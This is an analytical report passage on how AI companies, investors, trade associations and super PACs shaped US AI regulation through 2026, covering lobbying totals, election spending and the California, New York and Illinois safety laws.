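Liability and pacing threaten the widest range of firms, so they should provoke the broadest opposition. Export controls and open-weight limits benefit some AI firms. A government that proposes either can hope for support from a frontier developer, whereas the only firms to support a broad liability law might be those that expect someone else to pay. The table gives only the direction of each effect, not its size. A chip maker that loses a tenth of its sales will fight much harder than an application firm that loses a cheap supplier.

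### Coding the comments

The White House published 10,068 comments in April 2025. Carvão and colleagues read 45 of them closely, including comments from 16 large technology companies, five smaller ones and four venture investors or their representatives. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model to sort all the comments by type of organisation and to assign each one up to two of six "worldviews". Accelerationists want speed and little regulation, responsible AI advocates stress fairness and accountability, and open AI innovators promote open models and data. Safety advocates worry about catastrophic risks, supporters of public interest AI worry about rights and inclusion, and national security hawks worry about competition between states.

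The researchers discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or vague. That left 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller technology companies and venture firms, and 9,318 from everyone else, a group they called civil society. In an initial check, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on the type of organisation about 99% of the time and on the worldview about 85%.

The close reading found that almost every company wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI, and that large companies and venture investors both wanted federal law to override state AI laws. Large companies wanted uniform rules for their national operations, while investors wanted to make it easier for start-ups to enter the market. The companies disagreed about testing, liability, export controls and openness, and Meta and IBM opposed Anthropic on openness. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon mostly took accelerationist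 positions. Microsoft and IBM presented themselves as responsible AI advocates but preferred voluntary standards to binding ones. Anthropic was the main company to argue for safety requirements.

The labels are weaker evidence of the firms' interests than the close reading. The researchers told the model to attribute any comment that stressed American leadership in international competition to a national security hawk. Many companies would have used such language to please this White House, whatever they wanted from it. The 16 large companies did not include Nvidia, the firm with the most to lose from export controls. The model also classed trade associations as civil society, even those that represent technology companies.

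### Stakes and long contracts

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in frontier developers, which might lead investors and developers to lobby for the same things. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, reported on three such partnerships. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) lists publicly reported investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, $8 billion by Amazon in Anthropic and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic.

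The FTC's staff drew on confidential documents that the five companies had supplied under a legal order. They found that the cloud providers held significant equity in the developers and some rights to a share of their revenue. To varying degrees, the providers also had rights to be consulted and to receive exclusive or preferential treatment. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud, which the staff called "circular spending". The providers could also see the developers' sensitive technical and financial information while building competing models.

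The staff warned that contracts and technical barriers could make it harder for developers to change cloud providers. Two of the agency's commissioners dissented in part (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement*). The study was about competition, not lobbying, but a developer that cannot easily leave its provider has a reason not to offend it.

The sums have since grown much larger. By October 2026 Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic, and Google had an option to buy another $10 billion of shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Google can also tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic has in turn committed to buying at least $276 billion of cloud computing, with about $121 billion going to Google, $110 billion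 to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

Estimates of Anthropic's total computing bill vary, presumably because they count different commitments. Forlini (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion, while Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic also relies on the cloud companies to sell its models. Their marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

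These contracts leave Anthropic more exposed to pacing, and its three cloud providers less exposed, than their lines of business suggest. Anthropic owes the providers minimum payments as they deliver capacity, whether or not it uses that capacity. A compulsory slowdown could leave it paying for processors that it no longer needs for training. Its loss might be modest, though, because it could use some of the spare capacity to serve customers.

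### Whether investors and developers lobby alike

Google and Anthropic have often wanted opposite things from regulation. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (April 2025) "strongly supports" the export rule that Google had criticised the month before, and asks the government to strengthen it. Google's comment on the Action Plan favoured voluntary evaluations, while Anthropic's accepted compulsory tests. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, but Anthropic lobbied against a federal attempt to override state AI laws in 2025, according to a company-by-company record compiled by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Nvidia was among Anthropic's backers by June 2026, although Anthropic had called for stricter export controls in May.

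Microsoft's and OpenAI's positions were closer, at least on exports, where both objected to limits on computing in friendly countries. But each had its own reason to want foreign customers, so their agreement is poor evidence that one influenced the other.

A part-owner of an AI developer has a fairly weak reason to adopt the developer's position on regulation. Fortune reported in June 2026 that Google owned roughly 14% of Anthropic. At that share, a rule that helps Anthropic but hurts Google's other businesses benefits Google only if Anthropic gains more than about seven times what those businesses lose. Google's cloud contract with Anthropic lowers that ratio somewhat, because Google also gains if Anthropic can pay its bills.

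The investors also have limited power to make Anthropic follow them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that $8 billion of Amazon's investment converts into non-voting shares. Contracts cap both Amazon's and Google's stakes, and a special class of share gives Anthropic's founders lasting control. Anthropic also buys computing from several suppliers, and its Claude models are available on all three of the largest clouds (Anthropic, 2026). An investor may still persuade a developer to stay silent on an issue, but public comments would not show this.

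Venture investors claim to speak for small companies in general, but the evidence for that is also mixed. Carvão and colleagues attribute much of smaller technology firms' hostility to regulation to venture investors. Workday and ServiceNow, which the paper also counts as "small tech", were more willing to work within voluntary federal standards. Both are established software companies, so a new start-up might agree more closely with its investors.

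### Interest and conviction

Founders may also act on their beliefs about AI, and companies may worry about their staff and reputation. Much of the record is consistent with both these motives and the pursuit of profit. For example, Anthropic's leaders may support chip controls because they fear what the Chinese government would do with advanced AI, but the controls also hold back Anthropic's competitors.

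Elon Musk endorsed SB 1047 in 2024 even though he ran xAI, a frontier developer. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. Musk cited his more than 20 years of advocating AI regulation. He may have had a commercial motive if he expected the bill to hurt xAI's larger rivals more, but fixed compliance costs usually weigh most heavily on smaller firms.

Compliance costs alone also don't easily explain Anthropic's opposition to federal preemption, since one federal standard should be cheaper to follow than many state laws. But its record on SB 1047 is less clear. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic raised concerns that led legislators to soften the bill, and only then said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. This is consistent with a company that believed in regulation but wanted to limit its own burden, or with one that wanted credit for supporting a weaker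 law.

Several companies changed position while their business stayed much the same. In March 2025 OpenAI wanted protection from state laws on frontier-model security, but 14 months later it endorsed the Illinois safety bill. Google had asked for voluntary evaluations, but its later paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes a standards body that would verify developers' security practices before they release frontier models. After arguing against rules on model development, Andreessen Horowitz included a national transparency standard for AI models in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*.

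All three moved towards accepting some rules, probably because the alternatives had changed. States were passing safety laws, and a16z itself observed that both Republicans and Democrats were calling for Congress to act. A company that expects some regulation may support a tolerable version to avoid a worse one, even if its beliefs and products have not changed. One founder's change of heart is unlikely to explain all three shifts. OpenAI's growth may have made fixed compliance costs easier to afford, but that would not explain the change at a venture firm.

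Reputation seems to affect how companies argue more than which rules they accept. Microsoft and IBM sell to large organisations that worry about errors and legal trouble. Microsoft told the White House that customers must trust AI before they will adopt it widely, so the company has a commercial reason to talk about responsibility.

Staff pressure is harder to trace because public comments do not record arguments inside a company. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's employees and founders can together overrule the trust that helps govern the company, so personal convictions can have more influence there than in a company that ordinary shareholders control. But Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic's share filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, so even a company with strong convictions presents them differently to investors.

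## Trade associations and campaign funds

AI companies that disagree about regulation often fund the same trade associations. Their disagreements limit these associations, which can only take positions their members will accept. An election fund needs only a few donors to agree, and rival groups of AI donors set up competing funds for the 2026 elections.

### How an association reaches a position

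Procedures vary, but a trade association's staff usually draft a position, send it to the members' policy teams, and soften or drop whatever meets a serious objection. A board, on which big contributors often sit, settles the worst disputes. Larger companies usually pay higher annual dues, so a large company may have a veto in practice even where no company has a formal one. If a member that pays a fifth of the budget threatens to leave over a paragraph in a letter, the staff have to decide whether keeping the paragraph is worth losing that income.

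A rough calculation shows why a broad membership makes strong positions rare. Suppose that each member would accept four out of five of the staff's proposals, that members' objections are unrelated, and that one objection is enough to block a proposal. An association with six members could adopt about 26% of the proposals, and one with 20 members about 1%. Real companies' objections overlap, so the true figures are higher, but they still fall as the membership grows. On most disputed questions, a broad association will stay silent or make a demand vague enough for every member to accept, such as "one federal standard".

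Members of a trade association can unite against a bill even when their interests are divided. In 2024 TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which both represent large technology companies, opposed California's AI safety bill SB 1047. So did the Chamber of Progress, a centre-left industry group.

The Chamber of Progress takes money from companies but says they cannot vote on or veto its positions. This gives its staff more freedom, although an unhappy company can still stop paying. Its public line on AI is fairly general. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, says in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* that Washington is interested in federal AI standards but has put little energy into writing them. Saunders's *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It* describes a 65-page report in which the group argues that the Democrats' hard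 line on technology lost them working-class voters. Companies that disagree about audits or open models can all welcome that argument.

The Frontier Model Forum has a much narrower membership. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It focuses on safety research and shared practices, such as methods of testing models for dangerous abilities. Its members can work together on these tests even though Anthropic and OpenAI have disagreed about whether the law should require them. The Forum has produced technical cooperation but no common campaign on the law, although on Olson's theory a small group of similar companies should find joint action easiest.

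Groups that speak for start-ups can be blunter, because their members share a fear of fixed compliance costs and a few investors often fund the groups. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator launched in 2025, has campaigned against state AI laws. Its clear position may reflect agreement among its funders more than among start-ups.

An association can also avoid disputes by sticking to one subject. The Data Center Coalition, whose members want to build data centres, spent $420,000 on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). But Meta alone spent $7.1 million in that quarter, and a company of that size can lobby without an association's agreement.

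### What the companies spend on lobbying

The table gives quarterly federal lobbying totals for six companies. The 2025 figures for the four largest spenders come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Most of the later figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and Meta's comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The quarters differ between companies, so the table is better for comparing how much they spend than for measuring growth.

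| Company | 2025, $ million | 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.8 (July–September) | 5.9 (July–September) |
| Amazon | 4.4 (July–September) | 4.4 (January–March) |
| Google | 3.6 (July–September) | 3.6 (April–June) |
| Microsoft | 2.0 (July–September) | 2.7 (April–June) |
| Anthropic | 0.36 (January–March) | Nearly 2.0 (April–June) |
| OpenAI | 0.56 (January–March) | 1.2 (April–June) |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's lobbying spending is growing fastest, from a low base. Anthropic spent $3.1 million in 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026. OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million in the same half-year, while spending by Google and Microsoft stayed close to usual levels, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. POGO found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together then spent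 23% more in the third quarter than in the second.

These totals cover every subject on which a company lobbies, not just AI. In early 2026 Meta's lobbyists also worked on encryption and children's online safety, and Microsoft's on tax, digital trade and software patents. Even companies that work only on AI lobby on many subjects besides regulation. Anthropic was in dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, and its filing for that quarter lists defence procurement and its "acceptable use policy". A rise in its spending may therefore be due more to that dispute than to safety laws.

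Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* attributes $37.2 million of lobbying firms' revenue in the last quarter of 2025 to AI-related work, 38% more than a year earlier. Although this figure is limited to AI-related work, it still combines payments from companies that wanted opposite things.

### The rival election funds

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, started in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. Its Think Big arm is for Democrats and its American Mission arm is for Republicans. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists gifts of $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and $25 million from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026)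 also names Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and Perplexity, an AI search company, as donors.

The Brockmans gave to this network personally, although journalists often call it "OpenAI-backed". When OpenAI itself endorsed the Illinois safety bill, the network its president had helped to fund was attacking a congressional candidate over a similar law in New York. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to Trump's political funds in 2025, according to Pigman. That gift might matter more for regulation than the one to the super PAC, since Baumgartner and colleagues found that the administration's position predicted lobbying success better than money did. It is less clear whether Andreessen Horowitz's contribution came from the firm or its founders, since Gage names the two founders as the donors and Michigan Public names the firm.

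Estimates of how much the network raised differ widely. Pigman reports $125 million for the second half of 2025. In April 2026 the network announced more than $140 million, including its affiliates, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But a tracker run by researcher Molly White's newsletter, Citation Needed, shows $75.1 million for the network's committees. The announcements may include pledges, or money held by Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that need not disclose its donors. The smaller figure is safer to use because the public can check it.

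Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards and opposes attempts to freeze state laws without adequate federal rules. It also has an arm for each party. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, in February. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports a second donation in late July, which brought the total to $40 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending this money on elections. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, separately gave $1 million to the network, and some of the company's researchers gave to the network's super PACs.

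The $40 million therefore does not belong in a total of election spending. It may still have helped the network's campaigns, because a nonprofit that pays for its policy work with Anthropic's money can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates.

Employees did not always side with their employers. Dream NYC, an ally of Public First, drew support from staff at OpenAI as well as at Anthropic and the trading firm Jane Street. The two networks' aims are closer than they appear in their advertising. Both accept some safeguards and support protections for children online, and they mainly disagree about when federal law should override state law.

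Meta pays for its own committees from company funds. Michigan Public reports that Meta backs super PACs concerned with AI policy in Texas and California, and that Meta and Google fund another focused on California's legislature. Totals for congressional races leave out spending on state campaigns, so they understate how much Meta spends on elections.

Innovation Council Action, a newer group that opposes regulation, has pledged about $100 million, though a pledge is weaker evidence of spending than a filed expenditure. The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026) names the Winklevoss twins, who made their money in cryptocurrency, and people around Elon Musk's xAI among its reported donors. If people around Musk did contribute, their support would fit poorly with his endorsement of SB 1047 two years earlier.

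### The race in New York's 12th district

The most expensive contest between the two networks was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had worked for Palantir, co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish their safeguards. In October 2025 Bores entered a crowded race to succeed Jerry Nadler in Congress. The district is safely Democratic, so the primary would probably decide the seat.

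Leading the Future attacked Bores early, arguing in one advertisement that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. By the primary on 23 June, it had spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First had spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million. The difference may come from allies such as You Can Push Back, a super PAC founded by the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen, which spent nearly $2 million on Bores.

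Some of the money is hard to trace. Earle reports that Public First Action passed $3 million to a super PAC that supported Bores. If the nonprofit kept to Anthropic's condition, that $3 million came from other donors, whom it does not have to name. In the other network, Leading the Future sent more than $30 million across its campaigns through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's analysis of federal records. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

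Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, even though Public First had outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one. But Leading the Future gained little of what it wanted, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. It did not publicly celebrate, which a critic quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) took as a sign that the network knew it had not caused the defeat. Bores later said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

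One new member of Congress has little power over AI law. White told Michigan Public in June that the funds wanted to send a message to other candidates, and that the winning side would use its victories as a threat. On this view, Leading the Future was spending to deter other politicians from sponsoring bills like the RAISE Act. A candidate's defeat is a weak deterrent if the winner also supports AI safety.

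Together, the two networks had put $50.7 million into the primaries, and this race took about 42% of the total. They were much more cautious afterwards. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance specialists told Sledge that the funds had realised how unpopular AI had become. The funds may also have held back because a fund seeking allies in both parties has little to gain from helping to decide which party controls Congress.

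### The November results

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole campaign, according to White's tracker, which Stan cites. Gage uses a different tracker and puts the total at $72.3 million. Of this, $44.4 million came from groups that want stricter rules and $27.9 million from groups that want light regulation, so supporters of regulation spent more, at least on congressional candidates. Some of the groups that want stricter rules get funding from trade unions rather than AI companies.

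Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive general election. Its affiliates spent between $3.2 million and $4.8 million on her, depending on the source. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The network's candidates also lost House races in Montana and North Carolina, though White calls North Carolina a mixed result because the network's money went to the primary, which its candidate won. Most of the network's successes were in safe seats.

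In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, Hashim (2026) judged that the industry's funds had been ineffective while pro-safety funds "won big". Hashim expected members of Congress to fear the industry's money less and thought strong AI legislation was much more likely. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) similarly found that the pro-industry groups had struggled to turn their spending into victories.

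The industry funds clearly did badly, but saying that the pro-safety funds "won big" overstates their success. The Democrats whom Public First backed won, including Manny Rutinel in Colorado, whose Republican opponent had faced $600,000 of the network's spending. Its Republicans mostly lost, including Rhett Marques in Alabama, whom it had supported with $960,000 in the primary. Two other groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, opposed candidates who all lost in the general election, but nearly all of those candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. The swing to the Democrats explains these results at least as well as AI money does.

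### Why a win rate does not measure influence

Leading the Future copied its methods from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry funds, and one of its leaders is a former Fairshake adviser. After the 2026 elections, Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's money went to candidates who lost.

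A fund with no effect on elections could have a similar record. If it backed 74 favourites who each had a 95% chance of winning and 18 candidates with even odds, about 79 of the 92 would win on average, or 86%. Fairshake had 84 victories, or 91%. Luck or good forecasting could easily explain the small gap.

A string of election defeats does not show that campaign money had no effect. Donations to safe candidates may buy goodwill from people who will be in Congress anyway. A legislator may also drop a bill to avoid becoming the next target, which would not show up in election results. Fairshake's reputation owed much to the defeat of Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator, in 2024. In 2026 the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. White argues that lawmakers now have much less reason to fear Fairshake.

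AI funds never had a success like the one in 2024, and some politicians have already defied them. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, criticised AI super PAC money and won a seat in the state Senate. But Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028. A better test of its influence than the November results would compare how similar legislators act on AI bills when only some of them have reason to expect its money or its attacks.

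### Public opinion

AI companies are trying to buy influence on an issue where many voters already distrust them. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that 26% of voters have positive feelings about AI and 46% negative, and that only 10% of Americans are more excited than concerned about it. Pigman reports that Americans broadly favour AI safety measures and a more cautious approach.

The effect of these views on votes is less clear. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but Hashim thinks that AI decided few votes outside some local contests. Both may be true, because voters can care about an issue and still choose the same party as before. The poll question also combined AI with data centres, which raise separate local worries. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data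 centres.

The funds have often avoided mentioning AI in their campaigns. American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican in a Texas congressional primary. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), the advertisement called Gober a "Trump conservative" and did not explicitly mention AI. Gober won the nomination. Such a campaign can help elect a friendly candidate, but it does nothing to change public opinion on AI regulation, and changing public opinion was the approach that worked best for companies in Smith's study.

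Public opinion probably limits the companies most on simple, visible questions, such as whether to have safety rules at all or where to build a data centre. Few voters have a view on who should choose an auditor or how much computation should trigger a reporting duty, so companies meet less resistance on these details. The companies' own interests also differ most on such details.

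## Safety laws in the American states and the fight over federal preemption

While Congress argued over whether states should regulate AI, California and New York wrote the first American laws aimed at frontier developers. Both laws are milder than the states' original bills. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes to much of it.

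### Three bills in California and New York

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Models trained with over 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties only for developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | As passed: developers that spent over $100 million on training computation. As signed: revenue above $500 million |
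| Main duties | Safety plan, yearly outside audit, ability to shut a model down, reasonable care to prevent disasters | Published safety framework, a report on each new model, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | As passed: safety plan, incident reports, no release of models with an unreasonable risk of disaster. As signed: close to SB 53 |
| Support from AI firms | Anthropic (cautious), Elon Musk of xAI | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, once Hochul had agreed the changes |
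| Opposition | OpenAI, Google, Meta, venture investors, trade associations | Trade associations; OpenAI wanted other ways to comply | Trade associations with ties to Google and Meta |
| Main changes | No new regulator, fewer lawsuits before harm occurs | No outside audits | No ban on risky releases, lower fines |
| Outcome | Vetoed | Signed | Signed |

The split among developers changed the text of SB 1047. In July 2024 Anthropic sent legislators a letter proposing amendments, and they adopted several in August. The amended bill removed most of the state attorney general's power to sue over poor precautions before any harm had occurred, and it dropped a planned new regulator. It also required developers to take "reasonable care" against disasters instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that they would not happen.

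Dario Amodei described the bargaining in a December 2026 post, which 凤凰网 reproduced in full in its Chinese news report *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). During the bargaining, Anthropic had about 500 employees and did not count as a large AI company. Amodei concluded that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large company was neutral, and that all of them detested it. Anthropic tried to soften their opposition with a weaker text and, Amodei believes, nearly succeeded, but the companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict. One investor also threatened Anthropic to make it oppose the bill outright, in language that Amodei compares to the mafia's.

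Amodei was answering critics, so he had an interest in making compromise look necessary. His post is still useful evidence because it describes how one developer's support secured changes to the text but could not save the bill. The legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins despite opposition from most large developers, but Newsom vetoed it.

Newsom wrote in his veto message that the bill judged models by their size and cost, not by whether they were used in risky settings, so it could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. Taken at face value, this is an argument for a broader law, which the companies did not want. Newsom had also heard from the companies and from prominent Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, who opposed the bill. Public pressure to sign it, including a campaign by the actors' union, did not outweigh their opposition.

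Newsom then asked a group of experts to recommend a policy. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency and incident reporting, and Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, built SB 53 around similar ideas. According to Amodei, Anthropic had earlier drafted a stronger text that the bill's drafters drew on. The drafters weakened the bill to get one more large company to "at least neutral". Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits shortly before the final vote. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with the federal government or had signed the European Union's code of practice. The final law does not go that far, but it lets the state accept equivalent federal rules on incident reports.

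SB 53 fits the idea that a bill passes once part of the industry stops fighting it, but Newsom may simply have signed it because it followed advice he had asked for. Comparing SB 53 with SB 1047 cannot show which explanation is right, because the bills differ too much in content. SB 53 does not impose SB 1047's duty of care, so the companies had less reason to resist it.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, the bill was opposed by Tech:NYC, a trade group that Meta co-founded, and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA). Both groups also have ties to Google. They argued that the bill could conflict with federal policy and restrict AI development too broadly, and the CCIA asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. The AI Alliance also wrote to state leaders to oppose the bill.

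New York governors can negotiate changes with a bill's sponsors and sign it on the understanding that the legislature will enact those changes later. Hochul used this power to bring the RAISE Act close to California's SB 53. The changes removed the ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of disaster and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The sponsors kept some stricter terms, such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the signed version. Their support probably affected the text less than SB 53 did, because SB 53 gave Hochul a model that both companies already had to follow.

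### Why exempt firms objected

A start-up that spends $1 million on training would have had almost no duties under any of these bills. Yet Y Combinator organised a letter from more than a hundred start-ups opposing SB 1047, and Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill.

Part of the explanation is that founders and investors care about what a company may become. Suppose a venture fund owns stakes in 100 start-ups, and one eventually grows large enough for a safety law to cover it. That company might easily account for half the fund's value. If the law reduces the company's value by 4%, the fund loses 2%, even though the other 99 companies never have to file a report. Because venture returns depend so heavily on a few successes, an exemption for small firms can cover most of a fund's companies without protecting most of its money. Andreessen Horowitz has also invested directly in frontier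 developers, including OpenAI and xAI, so it would bear some of the cost from the start.

Fixed thresholds can also cover more firms over time because computing gets cheaper. A processor that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second needs about 7 million hours for 10^25 operations. At $2 an hour, that training run costs about $14 million, and a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the smaller run will cost only $3.5 million after five years, which many start-ups could afford.

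The type of threshold therefore matters as much as its level. SB 1047 would have covered only models that exceeded both a computation threshold and a cost of $100 million, so cheaper computing alone would not have brought a small developer under the law. A revenue threshold exempts small firms even if they train very large models. But any exemption makes the law less protective. As training methods improve, developers get more capability from the same computation, so a dangerous model may come from a company with little revenue or from a training run below the threshold.

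Some opponents feared that the thresholds would not last. SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise the computation threshold starting in 2027, and a legislature can amend any threshold. The $100 million condition would have limited the agency's discretion, so this fear is a stronger argument about future legislatures than about the bill itself.

Small firms also depend on models from larger ones. If a frontier developer had to fund audits, start-ups that build on its model might pay slightly more, but the increase would be tiny because the fixed cost would be spread over many customers. Losing access to the model would hurt them far more. SB 1047 would have required developers that published their weights to consider what others might do with modified copies, so a company such as Meta might have stopped publishing its best models. Amendments exempted small firms that modified a covered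 model from the developer's duties, but they could not oblige Meta to keep publishing.

Exempt firms objected less after the rules changed, but they did not stop objecting. Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, acknowledged that SB 53 made some allowance for start-ups, but objected that it still regulated how companies develop AI. This suggests that some investors had always been more concerned about the precedent of regulating development than about whether the rules covered their companies.

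### The rival bills in Illinois

In early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic backed competing bills in Illinois. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced on 4 February, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. Under the bill, a frontier developer would not be liable if its model killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or caused at least $1 billion in property damage, provided that the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the incident intentionally or recklessly.

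Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, quotes Anat Lior, a law professor who specialises in AI liability. Lior explained that when a company's activities are highly dangerous, its state of mind does not usually matter in law, and it pays for the harm even if it was careful. Under the more common standard of negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. SB 3444 would have protected even a careless developer. If a company skipped an obvious test and its model then helped someone build a biological weapon, victims would have had to prove recklessness or intent, which is much harder than proving negligence.

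The liability shield also covered only large developers, because the bill defined a frontier model as one that cost more than $100 million in computation to train, according to WIRED's account in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). A smaller company whose model caused the same disaster would have had no protection. The bill would have favoured large companies more directly than SB 53 does, although opponents of AI regulation often complain that safety laws favour such companies.

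An OpenAI spokesperson defended SB 3444 as a way to reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection and to report incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. It would also have made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. Anthropic was therefore willing to accept some liability, though it might expect fewer such claims than OpenAI because it earns most of its revenue from businesses.

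Experts told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. By mid-May both companies had endorsed another bill, SB 315. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* suggested that OpenAI had "seen which way the wind is blowing". SB 315 brought back the independent audits that California had dropped. According to Edinger's *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026), the audits are yearly and cover frontier developers' safety practices, and the bill passed with broad support. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

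Illinois offers better evidence than California that a split among AI firms can help regulation. When OpenAI asked for a liability shield in SB 3444, Anthropic, another frontier developer, told legislators that the industry did not need one. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in passing the country's strongest law. But Illinois had already banned AI therapy, and its legislators might have rejected SB 3444 without Anthropic's help. OpenAI also endorsed SB 315 when two other large states already had similar laws, so the extra burden was modest.

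### Reverse federalism and its limits

Chris Lehane's idea of "reverse federalism" explains why OpenAI could accept a state audit law while still wanting national rules. A developer usually offers the same model across the country, so if several large states require similar reports, it can prepare the reports once. Pritzker also presented the Illinois law as a substitute for federal action, and complained that many in Washington were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

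This arrangement suits companies only while states copy each other. Any state can demand more, and a developer that wants to serve the whole country may then have to meet the strictest state's rules. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the proposal put Anthropic at odds with other large technology companies. OpenAI had accepted Illinois's rules, but that did not commit it to accepting stricter ones elsewhere.

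### Attempts to override the states

Congress could end this competition between states by preempting their laws. The first serious attempt came in President Trump's budget bill of 2025. The House of Representatives passed a version that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure, partly to satisfy the rules for budget bills. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

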